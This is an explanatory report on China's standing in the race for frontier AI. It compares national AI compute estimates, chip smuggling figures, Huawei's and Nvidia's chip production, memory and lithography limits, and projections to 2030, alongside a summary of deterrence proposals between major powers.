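# China's position in the race to build advanced AI, compared with other states

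## What it takes to compete in advanced AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given date. As of early December 2026, American companies build the best of them. In *Geopolitics of AI*, the research group Epoch AI places the United States and China "far ahead of everyone else". The usual ranking of America's possible competitors puts China first, the United Arab Emirates some way behind, and Russia, North Korea and non-state groups lower still. This ranking rests on an argument about how much computing hardware a leading AI system needs and who can get it.

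### Models, chips and data centres

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how it responds to an input. In training, computers process huge amounts of text and other data and adjust the weights a little at a time to improve the model's output. Inference means running the finished model, whether to answer one question or to work on a piece of software for hours. Both use computing power, or "compute", and inference can take a large share of it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute to serve its products and the other half for research and training.

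Compute comes from AI chips, processors that perform huge numbers of simple multiplications at once. The most common are graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia, though Google and Amazon also design their own chips. Developers install these chips by the tens of thousands in data centres, which supply electricity, cooling and network links. Epoch AI defines an AI data centre as a group of neighbouring buildings, usually less than ten kilometres apart, that run specialised AI hardware under the same owner or operator.

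Chips differ so much in speed that a simple count is misleading, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), named after Nvidia's H100 chip. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that they divide a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, which is about 2,000 trillion. Nvidia's newer B300 is roughly 2.5 H100e and the Ascend 910C, from the Chinese company Huawei, is roughly 0.75, based on the entries in Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*. This measure ignores the speed of a chip's memory and of its links to other chips. Nvidia's H800 is slower than the H100 in both respects but counts as one full H100e because its peak speed is the same. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) therefore assumes that the H800 does less useful work.

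Governments can restrict trade in this hardware through export controls, which forbid sending certain goods or technology to certain buyers without a licence. The United States applies them to advanced AI chips. A company that cannot buy chips may still be able to rent them in someone else's data centre, often in another country. This is usually called remote access.

A developer also has to decide how to release a finished model. Most leading American companies keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify them. Users then get a trained model without needing the compute to train it, although they still need chips to run it.

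### The scale of a frontier project

OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It trained the model on more than 100,000 GPUs at a site in Texas, its largest training run to date, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The chips are Nvidia Blackwell GPUs, each equivalent to about 2.5 H100e, so the run had roughly 250,000 H100e available. OpenAI plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online next, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026).

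The total amount of arithmetic in a run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), is harder to establish because the makers of closed models have disclosed little since early 2025. The largest run with a known estimate is that of Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5×10^26 FLOP according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI also estimates that the run cost $490 million and used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity and 246 million H100-hours of chip time, equivalent to 100,000 H100s running continuously for a little over a hundred days. There have probably been larger runs since. *Model Size Scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a speculative figure of 1.3×10^27 FLOP for a leading model of 2026.

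Which data centre is largest depends on the measure. The power figures below come from Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The compute figures come from the changelog of Epoch AI's data-centre database and from its *Trends in AI* (2026).

| Operating site, November 2026 | Main user | Power for computing | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 818,000 H100e |
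| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 946 MW | 1,500,000 H100e |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | OpenAI | 824 MW | 1,019,000 H100e |

For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. Epoch AI bases its estimates on satellite images, permits and company statements, and expects four in five of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The compute figure for Colossus 2 is also uncertain. Elsewhere, Epoch AI puts a Huawei site of 81,000 H100e at 7% of Colossus 2, which would put Colossus 2 closer to 1.2 million H100e. Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of Abilene at $31.2 billion.

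A state that wanted to compete would need enough total computing power for much more than one training run. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that only a tenth of it went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, generating training data and unreleased models. Epoch AI estimates the computing power available to five American AI laboratories at the end of 2025. Its median estimates are that OpenAI had access to the equivalent of 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 600,000. The ranges around these figures are wide (DeepMind's runs from 1 million to 2.5 million).

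OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of this hardware. They rent it from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, so a frontier developer doesn't need its own chips if it can find a willing provider and pay the rent. For most countries, paying is the harder part. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that annual capital spending on AI worldwide is approaching $1 trillion, and that OpenAI alone expects to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. Cheap land and labour do little to help a poorer challenger. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, finds that computing equipment makes up the large majority of a data centre's capital cost and sells at similar prices everywhere.

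### Matching the leader and reaching a fixed level

Calling a state "capable" in AI can mean either that it can match the leader, whose systems keep improving, or that it can reach a fixed level of dangerous capability, such as a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen or find and exploit flaws in a power grid's software. People often confuse the two, but a state that never matches the leader can still reach the fixed level a few years later.

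To keep up with the leader, a country must expand its computing power as fast as the leader does. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and the cost of training them 3.5-fold a year. It also finds that the capacity of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The largest site in September 2024 had the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips, about a fifteenth of Colossus 2's capacity today.

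A fixed level of AI capability gets easier to reach over time. OpenAI needed 90 to 100 days to train GPT-4, the leading model of early 2023. Lee (2025) calculates in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that by December 2025 one Microsoft data centre could have carried out 23 runs of that size every month. The first model that Epoch AI estimates was trained with more than 10^26 FLOP came out in February 2025, and extrapolating the trend gives about 30 such models by the start of 2027. These fixed-compute comparisons understate how fast the barrier falls, because better methods also reduce the compute that a given ability requires. Open release can shorten the wait for that ability further. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities.

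The two questions call for different policies, and an influential proposal makes nearly the same division. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose deterrence between the major powers and nonproliferation towards anyone they consider a rogue actor. They are concerned with superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

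The deterrence half of the argument begins with one superpower coming close to building such a system. That superpower could dominate its rivals if it kept control of the system, and would endanger everyone if it didn't. The rivals therefore have good reason to sabotage the project, and they have the means, escalating from espionage and covert tampering to open cyberattacks and then missile strikes on data centres. Since each side can do this to the other, neither can expect to complete a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. It works by influencing a government's intentions, and it assumes that the government weighs consequences and that the project is large enough to find and attack.

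Hendrycks and colleagues define rogue actors as "terrorist groups and small pariah states", judge them too unpredictable to deter, and propose limiting what they can do. Advanced chips would be controlled as enriched uranium is now. Sellers would apply for a licence identifying the chips and the buyer, owners would report every resale or move, and inspectors would check that the chips were at their recorded locations. AI companies would also protect their model weights from theft and block malicious customers.

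Much of this rests on the claim that compute determines capability, for which the paper cites a correlation of over 95% between training compute and benchmark performance. The correlation is a good reason to think that chip controls hold back training, but it is much weaker evidence that they would stop a group that downloads a finished model. The two categories also overlap. In the paper's example of smuggling, a firm in Singapore diverts licensed chips to China, which is a party to the deterrence half of the scheme rather than a small pariah state.

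In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon doubts that the contest between great powers is the main danger. He argues that even very advanced AI would not free a nuclear-armed state from the threat of nuclear retaliation, because a perfect first strike or a perfect defence is too complex and nobody could test it in advance. He worries more about the spread of biological and chemical weapons to individuals and small groups. If Fearon is right, the level of AI capability that would put such weapons within their reach deserves at least as much attention as which state leads.

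### The argument for the usual ranking

The case for putting China second and the others well behind comes down to five premises.

1. Frontier AI needs more compute than all but a few companies and states can assemble.
2. A state gets compute by making chips, or by having permission to buy or rent chips that others make.
3. China can do some of both, and it has strong developers to make use of the result.
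4. The UAE depends on permission, while Russia, North Korea and non-state groups lack both routes at any serious scale.
5. Falling costs and the open release of models weaken the barrier over time.

Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

Few authors write such a ranking down. The most explicit is by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He lists those who might use AI to seize or entrench power "in order of severity": the Chinese Communist Party, democracies that are competitive in AI, non-democratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies. The list ranks danger, and a ranking of capacity would hardly put democracies below China, but his reasons are largely about capacity. He describes China as "second only to the United States in AI capabilities"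 and the country most likely to overtake it. He says other non-democratic states with large data centres can run frontier AI but cannot advance the frontier, and that North Korea has no significant AI industry. He names neither the UAE nor Russia, so their places in the usual ranking have to be inferred from the premises.

Amodei is not a neutral judge, since his company, Anthropic, competes with Chinese developers and he goes on to argue against selling China chips or the tools to make them. But even Anthropic's policy paper of May 2026 makes China's position depend on American policy. In its scenario where China is close to the frontier in 2028, American policymakers have either loosened the restrictions on compute or failed to build on their lead.

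He puts AI companies in a separate tier, so "non-state group" here means a terrorist, criminal or extremist organisation, or a handful of individuals, that acts without a government's backing and trains no frontier models. A large AI company counts towards the capacity of its home country. OpenAI is not a state, but it controls more compute than almost any government, and the fourth premise would make no sense if it grouped OpenAI with terrorist organisations.

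The premise about compute is open to question. If most of a leader's spending goes on finding out what works, a follower who learns the answer can skip much of the search. Denain and Wu looked for this effect in two Chinese companies. Z.ai reported spending $216 million on rented research compute in the year to mid-2025, a small fraction of OpenAI's bill. By October 2026 it had the open-weight model that came within six to seven months of the frontier in cyber capabilities, though its budget had presumably grown by then. A company that copies should put a larger share of its research compute into final training runs than a leader does. MiniMax's share is 23%, compared with OpenAI's 10%, but Z.ai's is only 12%. With data from only three companies, Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive.

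Falling costs bring any fixed level of AI capability within reach of more states, and eventually of some groups. They do much less to help a state catch up with the United States, because American developers buy the same cheaper chips, use the same better methods, and have more money to spend on both. To close that gap, a follower has to increase its compute faster than the leader does, or get more out of each chip.

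## How much AI computing power each country has

Published estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute range from just over 5% to 15%, while the American share is about three quarters by almost any method. The estimates for China differ mostly because a chip can be located in one country, owned by a company from another and used by a customer in a third. ChinaTalk mentions a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that involves the American cloud company Oracle and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. If Oracle owns those chips and ByteDance rents them, they count as Malaysian by location, American by ownership and Chinese by use.

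### Customs records, sales records and known clusters

The newest estimate, from Epoch AI's AI Chip Imports explorer, counts computing power by location. Released in October 2026, the explorer combines customs records with data on the chips that China makes itself, and it is the source of the shares of 72% for the United States and about 10% for China. Customs records are useful here because nearly all AI chips start out in Taiwan, so they must cross a border to reach almost any buyer, which leaves a record. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that almost all of the world's AI computing power depends on chips from a single Taiwanese foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. Taiwan also does nearly all advanced AI chip packaging, the step that joins the processor to its memory, according to 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on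 the explorer.

According to 何, the explorer shows that the United States took 78% of the compute acquired in the first half of 2026, so its share is still rising. It also shows that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but 10% of their computing power, so the average AI chip in China has about half the rated speed of the average chip elsewhere. Export controls are one reason, since they limit which chips Chinese companies can buy.

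One weakness of customs data is that goods can move on after they arrive. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports. Analysts have to decide which country's record to believe, but at the prices in the largest known smuggling case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy only about 180,000 H100 equivalents, less than 1% of the world's stock.

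The second method counts chips by who owns them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) starts from chip makers' sales and divides the chips among buyers using company accounts, capital spending and analysts' estimates. Its figure for China combines Nvidia's revenue from chips designed for the Chinese market, Nvidia's earlier sales there, and all of Huawei's Ascend chips. By this count, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and their share had been falling. Google alone owned about 25%, and the five largest American data-centre companies (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) together owned 71%, up from 63% in early 2024.

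This figure for China excludes smuggled chips and any computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. It also covers only chips designed by Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon, so it misses those from smaller Chinese designers.

The third method is the oldest, and its results are now out of date. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) compiled a database of known AI clusters and added up their performance by country, which gave the United States about 75% of the total and China 15%. People still quote these numbers, but the database covered only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance in March 2025. With a sample that small, a country's share depends heavily on whose clusters the researchers happened to find. If they missed a larger share of American companies' clusters than of China's, 15% was too high. It could also have been too low. Federal Reserve staff (2026), working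 from Epoch AI's cluster data, treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds because China discloses so little.

### China's share at the end of 2025

The gap between 5% and 10% looks large, but most of it closes once the counts include the same chips.

China's legally bought and home-made compute totals about 1.2 million H100e, or about 5.5% of the world's stock. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) equates the almost 300,000 H100e in publicly alleged smuggling cases to a quarter of this compute, which implies the 1.2 million total. ChinaTalk's figures give a similar total, with 460,000 H100e from legal foreign purchases and 700,000 from Huawei, but both figures rest largely on Epoch AI's data. Epoch AI also puts 660,000 H100e at roughly 3% of the world's stock, which implies a world total of about 22 million. China's 5.5% share is in line with the ownership data.

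Epoch AI's median estimate, based on court cases and press reports, is that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s (H100e) have been smuggled into China. Adding them raises China's total to 1.86 million H100e and its share of the world total to about 8.5%. The world total doesn't change because it is based on chip makers' sales, which already include every smuggled Nvidia chip under another buyer's name.

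ChinaTalk also counts about 204,000 H100e from nine smaller Chinese chip makers, led by Alibaba's chip unit T-Head, and about a million H100e that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. The table adds these groups one at a time.

| Chips included | China | World | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases and Huawei's chips | 1.2 million H100e | 22 million | 5.5% |
| Plus smuggled chips | 1.86 million | 22 million | 8.5% |
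| Plus other Chinese makers | 2.06 million | 22.2 million | 9.3% |
| Plus compute rented abroad | 3.09 million | 22.2 million | 14% |

The figure in the third row is close to the 10% in the customs data. This is plausible because both cover chips that are physically in China, and customs records can include a smuggled server if China logs its arrival. Some of the agreement may be coincidental, because the customs figure includes data from 2026.

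For most purposes, 8.5% is a reasonable central estimate of China's share of world AI compute at the end of 2025, which means the United States had eight or nine times as much as China. The estimate is uncertain, partly because it depends on how much compute was smuggled into China. Epoch AI's 90% range for smuggling is 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e, which by itself could put China's share anywhere from 7% to 13%. At the top of that range, most of the AI compute in China would be smuggled. The world total is also approximate. In May 2026 Epoch AI put it at around 20 million H100e, which would make China's share 9.3%, based on its 1.86 million.

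The figure for rented compute is the weakest. ChinaTalk puts it at 600,000 to 1.8 million H100e, which includes a multiplier for undiscovered deals. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud companies what share of their compute serves Chinese firms, and none would say. Its total of 2.8 million H100e is a little below the table's because it assumes less smuggling. A second ChinaTalk article estimated how much compute China would need to train and run its models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The two authors compared notes only after finishing, which is mildly reassuring. Even so, the first article describes its estimate as reliable only to within an order of magnitude.

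Counting in H100e probably understates how many users China can serve with its Nvidia chips. China bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20 chips, which add only 224,000 H100e to the total because Nvidia slowed them down to comply with American rules. But the H20 has a lot of memory bandwidth, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 for inference. H100e may overstate what China gets from Huawei's chips, because few outsiders have checked whether these reach their rated speed in practice.

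Sales figures also include chips that are not yet running. Chip makers book revenue when they deliver chips to a server assembler, and Epoch AI notes that installation can take weeks or months more. All of these totals also still include chips that have burnt out.

### Everyone else

The United States and China together account for 82% of the compute in the customs data. In the cluster data for May 2025, Epoch AI had already found that Germany, Japan and France, which used to be strong in conventional supercomputers, had only marginal shares.

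Other countries control less than 18%, because that figure counts compute by location. American cloud companies often build data centres abroad and still own the chips in them. ChinaTalk believes that projects in Southeast Asia make up the largest part of the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad, so some of the compute counted as Southeast Asian serves Chinese customers. A government that hosts such a data centre can tax and regulate it, and might seize it in an emergency, but that does not amount to having the compute to train a national model.

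### What China reports about itself

Chinese companies publish little about their data centres, so outsiders often work from satellite images. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* concludes that one building at a Huawei site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, was running in August 2026, since the structure was complete and the cooling fans left coloured smears in the image, a sign that they were turning. To estimate how many chips the site's buildings hold, it relies partly on a reported rack occupancy rate of about 76% for the surrounding district. Future capacity is even harder to estimate, and the Federal Reserve staff left China out of their chart of planned clusters for lack of information.

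The Chinese government publishes national totals in exaflops (billions of billions of operations per second). These can't be compared with H100e unless one knows the precision, meaning how many bits the computer uses for each number, because computers process shorter numbers faster. H100e uses the 8-bit rate. An H100 is half as fast on 16-bit numbers, and on ordinary 32-bit numbers it performs 67 trillion operations per second, a thirtieth of its 8-bit rate.

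The Chinese government aimed for 300 exaflops of national computing capacity at 32-bit precision by 2025, according to *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025). That equals about 4.5 million H100s at the chip's 32-bit speed, or 150,000 if the target is misread as an 8-bit figure. Neither number is a sensible estimate of China's AI compute, because the target covers all kinds of computing. Hanso's account of the 2023 capacity includes 14 national supercomputing centres and 633 large data centres, and much of what they run has nothing to do with AI.

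A later official figure, which is supposed to cover AI only, comes from a government speech cited in a reader's comment on ChinaTalk's article. It puts China's AI compute at 1,590 exaflops at the end of 2025, but the comment doesn't state the numerical precision. If the figure is 8-bit, it equals about 800,000 H100e, less than the legally acquired and domestically made chips alone. If it is 16-bit, it equals 1.6 million H100e, close to the 1.86 million in the table. If it is 32-bit, China would have had more AI compute than the whole world did. The 16-bit reading is the most plausible, but it was chosen because it matches outside estimates, so it can't also confirm them.

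### National totals and single sites

A country's total computing power is a poor guide to the largest model it can train. Chips constantly exchange results during a training run, so developers prefer to put them in one place with very fast links between them. China's 1.86 million H100e is seven times what OpenAI had available for GPT-6 Astra, but it is spread across many locations and owners, and it mixes several generations of Nvidia and Huawei chips. Some of the smuggled chips arrived in orders of 200 or 300.

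China's largest known site, Horinger, has 81,000 H100e, though the country may have larger ones that outsiders haven't identified. According to Epoch AI's list of record holders, the largest site in the world in August 2024 was a Google data centre with 80,000 H100e, so on this measure Horinger is two years behind the world's largest sites.

It is also an expensive way to get compute. Horinger cost about $79,000 per H100e, compared with about $32,000 for Colossus 2, based on the August 2026 figures in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. Horinger also needs roughly two and a half times as much power per H100e.

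Even these comparisons may overstate both sites' computing power, since Epoch AI doesn't require a network between a data centre's buildings. Horinger has three buildings, the largest of which holds about 40,000 H100e. The Chinese delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on a domestic cluster of 50,000 accelerators, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* sets out to test. If all the accelerators were Huawei Ascend 910Cs, the cluster would equal about 38,000 H100e.

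Still, if all three buildings at Horinger could work together, and if Huawei's chips did as much useful work for their rated speed as Nvidia's, the site would take a little over four months to supply the 246 million H100-hours that Grok 4 needed. The speculative figure for a leading model of 2026 is 2.6 times larger and would take about eleven months, by which time the American developers would have moved on to newer models.

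Sources disagree on whether Chinese developers can use compute abroad to make up for smaller sites at home. ChinaTalk doubts that they can use it for large training runs because of latency, the delay in sending data over long distances. The same reader who cited the government speech disagrees, and suggests that Chinese restrictions on sending user data overseas are the bigger obstacle. The reader seems right about latency. It matters if a single run is split between Johor and Beijing, but if all the chips are in Johor, they exchange results with one another there, and the developer in Beijing only has to send instructions and data.

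A country's total computing power matters more for everything apart from the final training run, because that other work can run on many separate clusters. China's position looks worst on this measure. At the end of 2025, OpenAI alone was using nearly as much computing power as there was in all of China, including smuggled chips. The five American developers in Epoch AI's data together used the equivalent of 6.1 million H100 chips.

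All these totals are a year old, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that world compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. It also reports that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of Google's in-house chips in the third quarter of 2026, more than China's entire stock at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projects that, if trends hold, the largest training run two years on could use around 2.5 million H100e, which would also exceed that stock.

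At that rate of growth, China would have to add about 3 million H100e in a year just to keep its 8.5% share. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong in November 2026 because Beijing had not yet let them in. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so the whole stockpile could cover a fifth of what China needs.

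## Whether China can make enough AI chips of its own

China would have to add about 3 million H100e in a year to keep its share of the world's computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the country's leading designer of AI chips, will make 880,000 H100e in 2026. The combined total of China's other AI chip companies was less than a third of Huawei's by the end of 2025. The shortfall comes mainly from two steps in making a chip: printing the circuits and supplying the memory.

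### What an AI chip needs

China has plenty of companies that design AI chips, including Huawei (which makes the Ascend series), Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba.

A foundry then turns the design into a logic die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. The die's speed depends largely on how many transistors, or tiny switches, fit on it. The Taiwanese foundry TSMC makes Nvidia's dies. Huawei has to rely on SMIC, China's leading foundry, because American rules bar TSMC from making advanced AI chips for Chinese companies.

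The logic die needs a constant supply of data, so it sits beside high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of ordinary memory dies. The leading makers are SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. China's main producer is ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), whose HBM is about two generations behind.

Packaging joins the logic dies to the memory on a thin, densely wired piece of silicon called an interposer. Epoch AI considers packaging a relative strength for China, because Chinese firms have spent decades assembling chips for the rest of the world. TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* calls China's access to packaging severely constrained, but it refers to the advanced type that TSMC developed.

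Finally, developers need software to run their models on the chip. Nvidia's CUDA is more than a decade older than Huawei's equivalent, CANN. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) reports that developers often complain that CANN is unstable and poorly documented. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips.

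### The limits on printing and memory

SMIC's difficulty is with lithography, in which a machine uses light to project a circuit pattern onto silicon. Light of a shorter wavelength can draw finer lines. The most advanced machines, made by the Dutch company ASML, use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and export controls keep them out of China. SMIC uses older deep-ultraviolet machines, so it draws its finest layers in several exposures. Each extra exposure slows production, raises costs and adds a chance of error.

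SMIC has reached the 5–7 nm class of manufacturing with this method. (These numbers name generations and no longer measure any part of the chip.) Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its new Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold lead until 2030, since China probably won't have its own EUV machines before then.

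SMIC also loses more chips to defects. In 2025, Blablová and Rahman estimated that its yield (the share of chips that work) was below 50% for 7 nm chips, compared with 90% at TSMC. A larger die is more likely to contain a defect, which is probably why Huawei made the logic dies in its 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, 40% smaller than those in the older 910C. The new chip is therefore slower, at about 0.5 H100e compared with 0.75 for the 910C.

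Another reason for this step backwards, McGuire suggests in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, is that TSMC may have made most of the dies in the older Ascend chips. TSMC produced nearly 3 million Ascend dies in 2023 and 2024, after Huawei got round the export controls by ordering through a shell company. A teardown of the 910C also found TSMC dies. SMIC's record of making large AI chips may therefore be much shorter than Huawei's sales suggest.

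Memory is the tighter limit in 2026. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million HBM stacks in late 2024, just before American controls on HBM took effect, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. CXMT can't yet replace it. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that the company had begun making small quantities of HBM3E, the type of memory in Nvidia's H200. In October, Hess (2026), in *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market*, put the yield at only 20% to 30%. The lower figure appears to be the combined yield of two stages. HardverFokusz.hu's *2026 végén indul a CXMT HBM3E tömeggyártása* (2026), a Hungarian summary of a Reuters report, gives yields of 30% for making the memory dies and 70% for the later steps, or about 20% overall. It also reports that CXMT's HBM3E performs more like HBM3,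 the previous generation.

Huawei's designs reflect the scarcity of HBM. The Ascend 950 comes in two versions with the same logic dies. The 950DT has HBM and can move 4 terabytes of data a second. The 950PR moves only 1.6 terabytes a second, probably because it uses cheaper memory similar to that in phones. Huawei sells the 950PR for the stage of inference in which a model reads the user's prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic but moves less data. Writing the answer needs faster memory, because the chip has to read the model's weights again for every word or part of a word.

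### The gap in 2026

Epoch AI estimates how many chips Huawei and Nvidia will make in 2026 and converts those figures into H100 equivalents (H100e). Dividing each company's H100e total by its number of chips gives its average speed per chip.

| 2026 production | Huawei | Nvidia | Nvidia's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | 3.9 times |
| Average speed per chip | 0.59 H100e | 3.9 H100e | 6.6 times |
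| Total compute | 880,000 H100e | 23 million H100e | 26 times |

Nvidia makes about four times as many chips as Huawei, and each is nearly seven times as fast, so Nvidia's chips provide about 26 times as much computing power in total. Epoch AI rounds this to 25. Huawei's total is therefore less than 4% of Nvidia's, and would be only 6% under the estimates most favourable to Huawei.

Much of Huawei's production also depends on foreign memory. Epoch AI expects it to make 750,000 of the 950PR, 320,000 of the 950DT, and 430,000 of the 910C, with the 910Cs using stockpiled or smuggled high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Of the 950DTs, 240,000 would use Chinese HBM and the other 80,000 would use smuggled HBM. The chips with foreign HBM would supply computing power equivalent to roughly 370,000 Nvidia H100s, more than 40% of the total, and Huawei can't repeat most of that once the stockpile is gone.

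The comparison covers only Nvidia and Huawei, leaving out Google's and Amazon's chips and those of Huawei's Chinese rivals. It also measures only arithmetic, where Huawei is weakest. The 950DT has half the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's B300, and if it sells for about $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, the two chips offer the same bandwidth per dollar. However, Nvidia has better software, so its customers probably get more of the rated speed.

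### Projections to 2030

Epoch AI projects Huawei's output from the supply of Chinese HBM. It uses forecasts by the research firm SemiAnalysis that CXMT will devote 30,000 wafers (the silicon discs on which factories print chips) a month to HBM at the end of 2026 and 100,000 a month at the end of 2028. In the projection, Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM at first and 65% by 2028, as other Chinese designers compete for it.

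Without foreign high-bandwidth memory, Huawei would make the equivalent of about 1 million Nvidia H100 chips in 2028, while Nvidia would make the equivalent of nearly 100 million. Huawei's output would be only slightly higher than in 2026, when it still had foreign high-bandwidth memory to use, despite two years of rapid growth in Chinese memory production.

Lack of memory accounts for most of Huawei's gap with Nvidia in 2026, but by 2028 its slower chips would matter almost as much. If only Huawei chips with Chinese HBM count, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory in 2026 and gets 2.7 times as much compute from each gigabyte, giving it almost 200 times as much compute in total. By 2028, Nvidia would have only 11 times as much memory but get nine times as much compute from each gigabyte, so its total would be about 100 times Huawei's.

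These projections could be too low, because they exclude chips without HBM, such as the 950PR, which make up half of Huawei's units in 2026. Huawei's published plans to 2029 include no further models of that kind, though it could change them if memory stays scarce. Smuggling could also add to the total, but even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese makers supplied to it, at a cost of over $40 billion, it would reach only 11% of Nvidia's output.

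In a rough calculation for 2030, Epoch AI generously assumes that Chinese companies will process 2 million memory wafers a month, well above one estimate of 1.4 million, and devote 30% of them to high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Huawei would then make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million Nvidia H100 chips a year, at most 18% of what Nvidia would have made in 2028.

Huawei sped up its plans in September 2026 and now aims for a sevenfold, rather than fourfold, gain in performance over two generations of chips. Somala and Bye (2026) explain in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that part of the gain comes from redesigning the chips for less precise arithmetic, which lets the same silicon do more calculations. They still expect Huawei to be about four years behind Nvidia in 2030, both in the speed of its chips and the compute it produces.

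Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese companies, including what they import or rent. Future Chinese chip production is uncertain, and with strict US controls in force, the paper's projected American lead in 2030 ranges from fivefold if that production grows fast to 17-fold if it grows slowly.

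### Larger systems and stacked chips

Huawei tries to make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Nvidia's current racks link 72 chips so that each chip can exchange data with any other at full speed. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 links 384 chips across 16 racks, and its Atlas 950 SuperPoD, due at the end of 2026, will link 8,192. At their rated speed, the chips in one SuperPoD equal about 4,100 H100 equivalents, or 23 Nvidia racks filled with B300s.

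Liao argues in *Huawei's Interconnect Bet* that this is the core of Huawei's strategy and that the speed of any single chip matters less. The approach suits mixture-of-experts models, which divide their parameters into many "experts" and use only a few of them for each piece of text. Developers can spread the experts over many chips, so each chip stores and computes less.

Huawei can't link all 8,192 chips in a SuperPoD to one another at full speed. It groups 64 chips into a rack, 16 racks into a pod and eight pods into a SuperPoD, and data travelling between distant chips may have to queue for shared connections. Software can keep most traffic local, but Huawei hasn't published the measurements outsiders need to judge how well this works. Building larger systems also doesn't increase the supply of chips, and Huawei's entire output for 2026 would fill only about 180 SuperPoDs.

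Huawei's longer-term plan is LogicFolding, which stacks logic dies to fit more transistors into the same area without finer lithography. Huawei is trying the method first on its Kirin phone chips, and reports that partly folding the 2026 model into two layers raised its density by 54%. The first folded Ascend chip is due in 2030, and Huawei hopes to match the density of a 1.4 nm process by 2031.

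AI chips are much harder to stack than phone chips because they are larger and hotter. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre phone die with a 70% yield. At the same defect density, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work. If a factory bonded pairs without testing the dies first, about half of the small stacks would work, but fewer than 2% of the large ones. Testing each die before bonding avoids much of the loss from pairing good dies with defective ones, but the factory still has to throw away most of the large dies. An AI chip also gives off hundreds of watts of heat, compared with perhaps ten for a phone chip.

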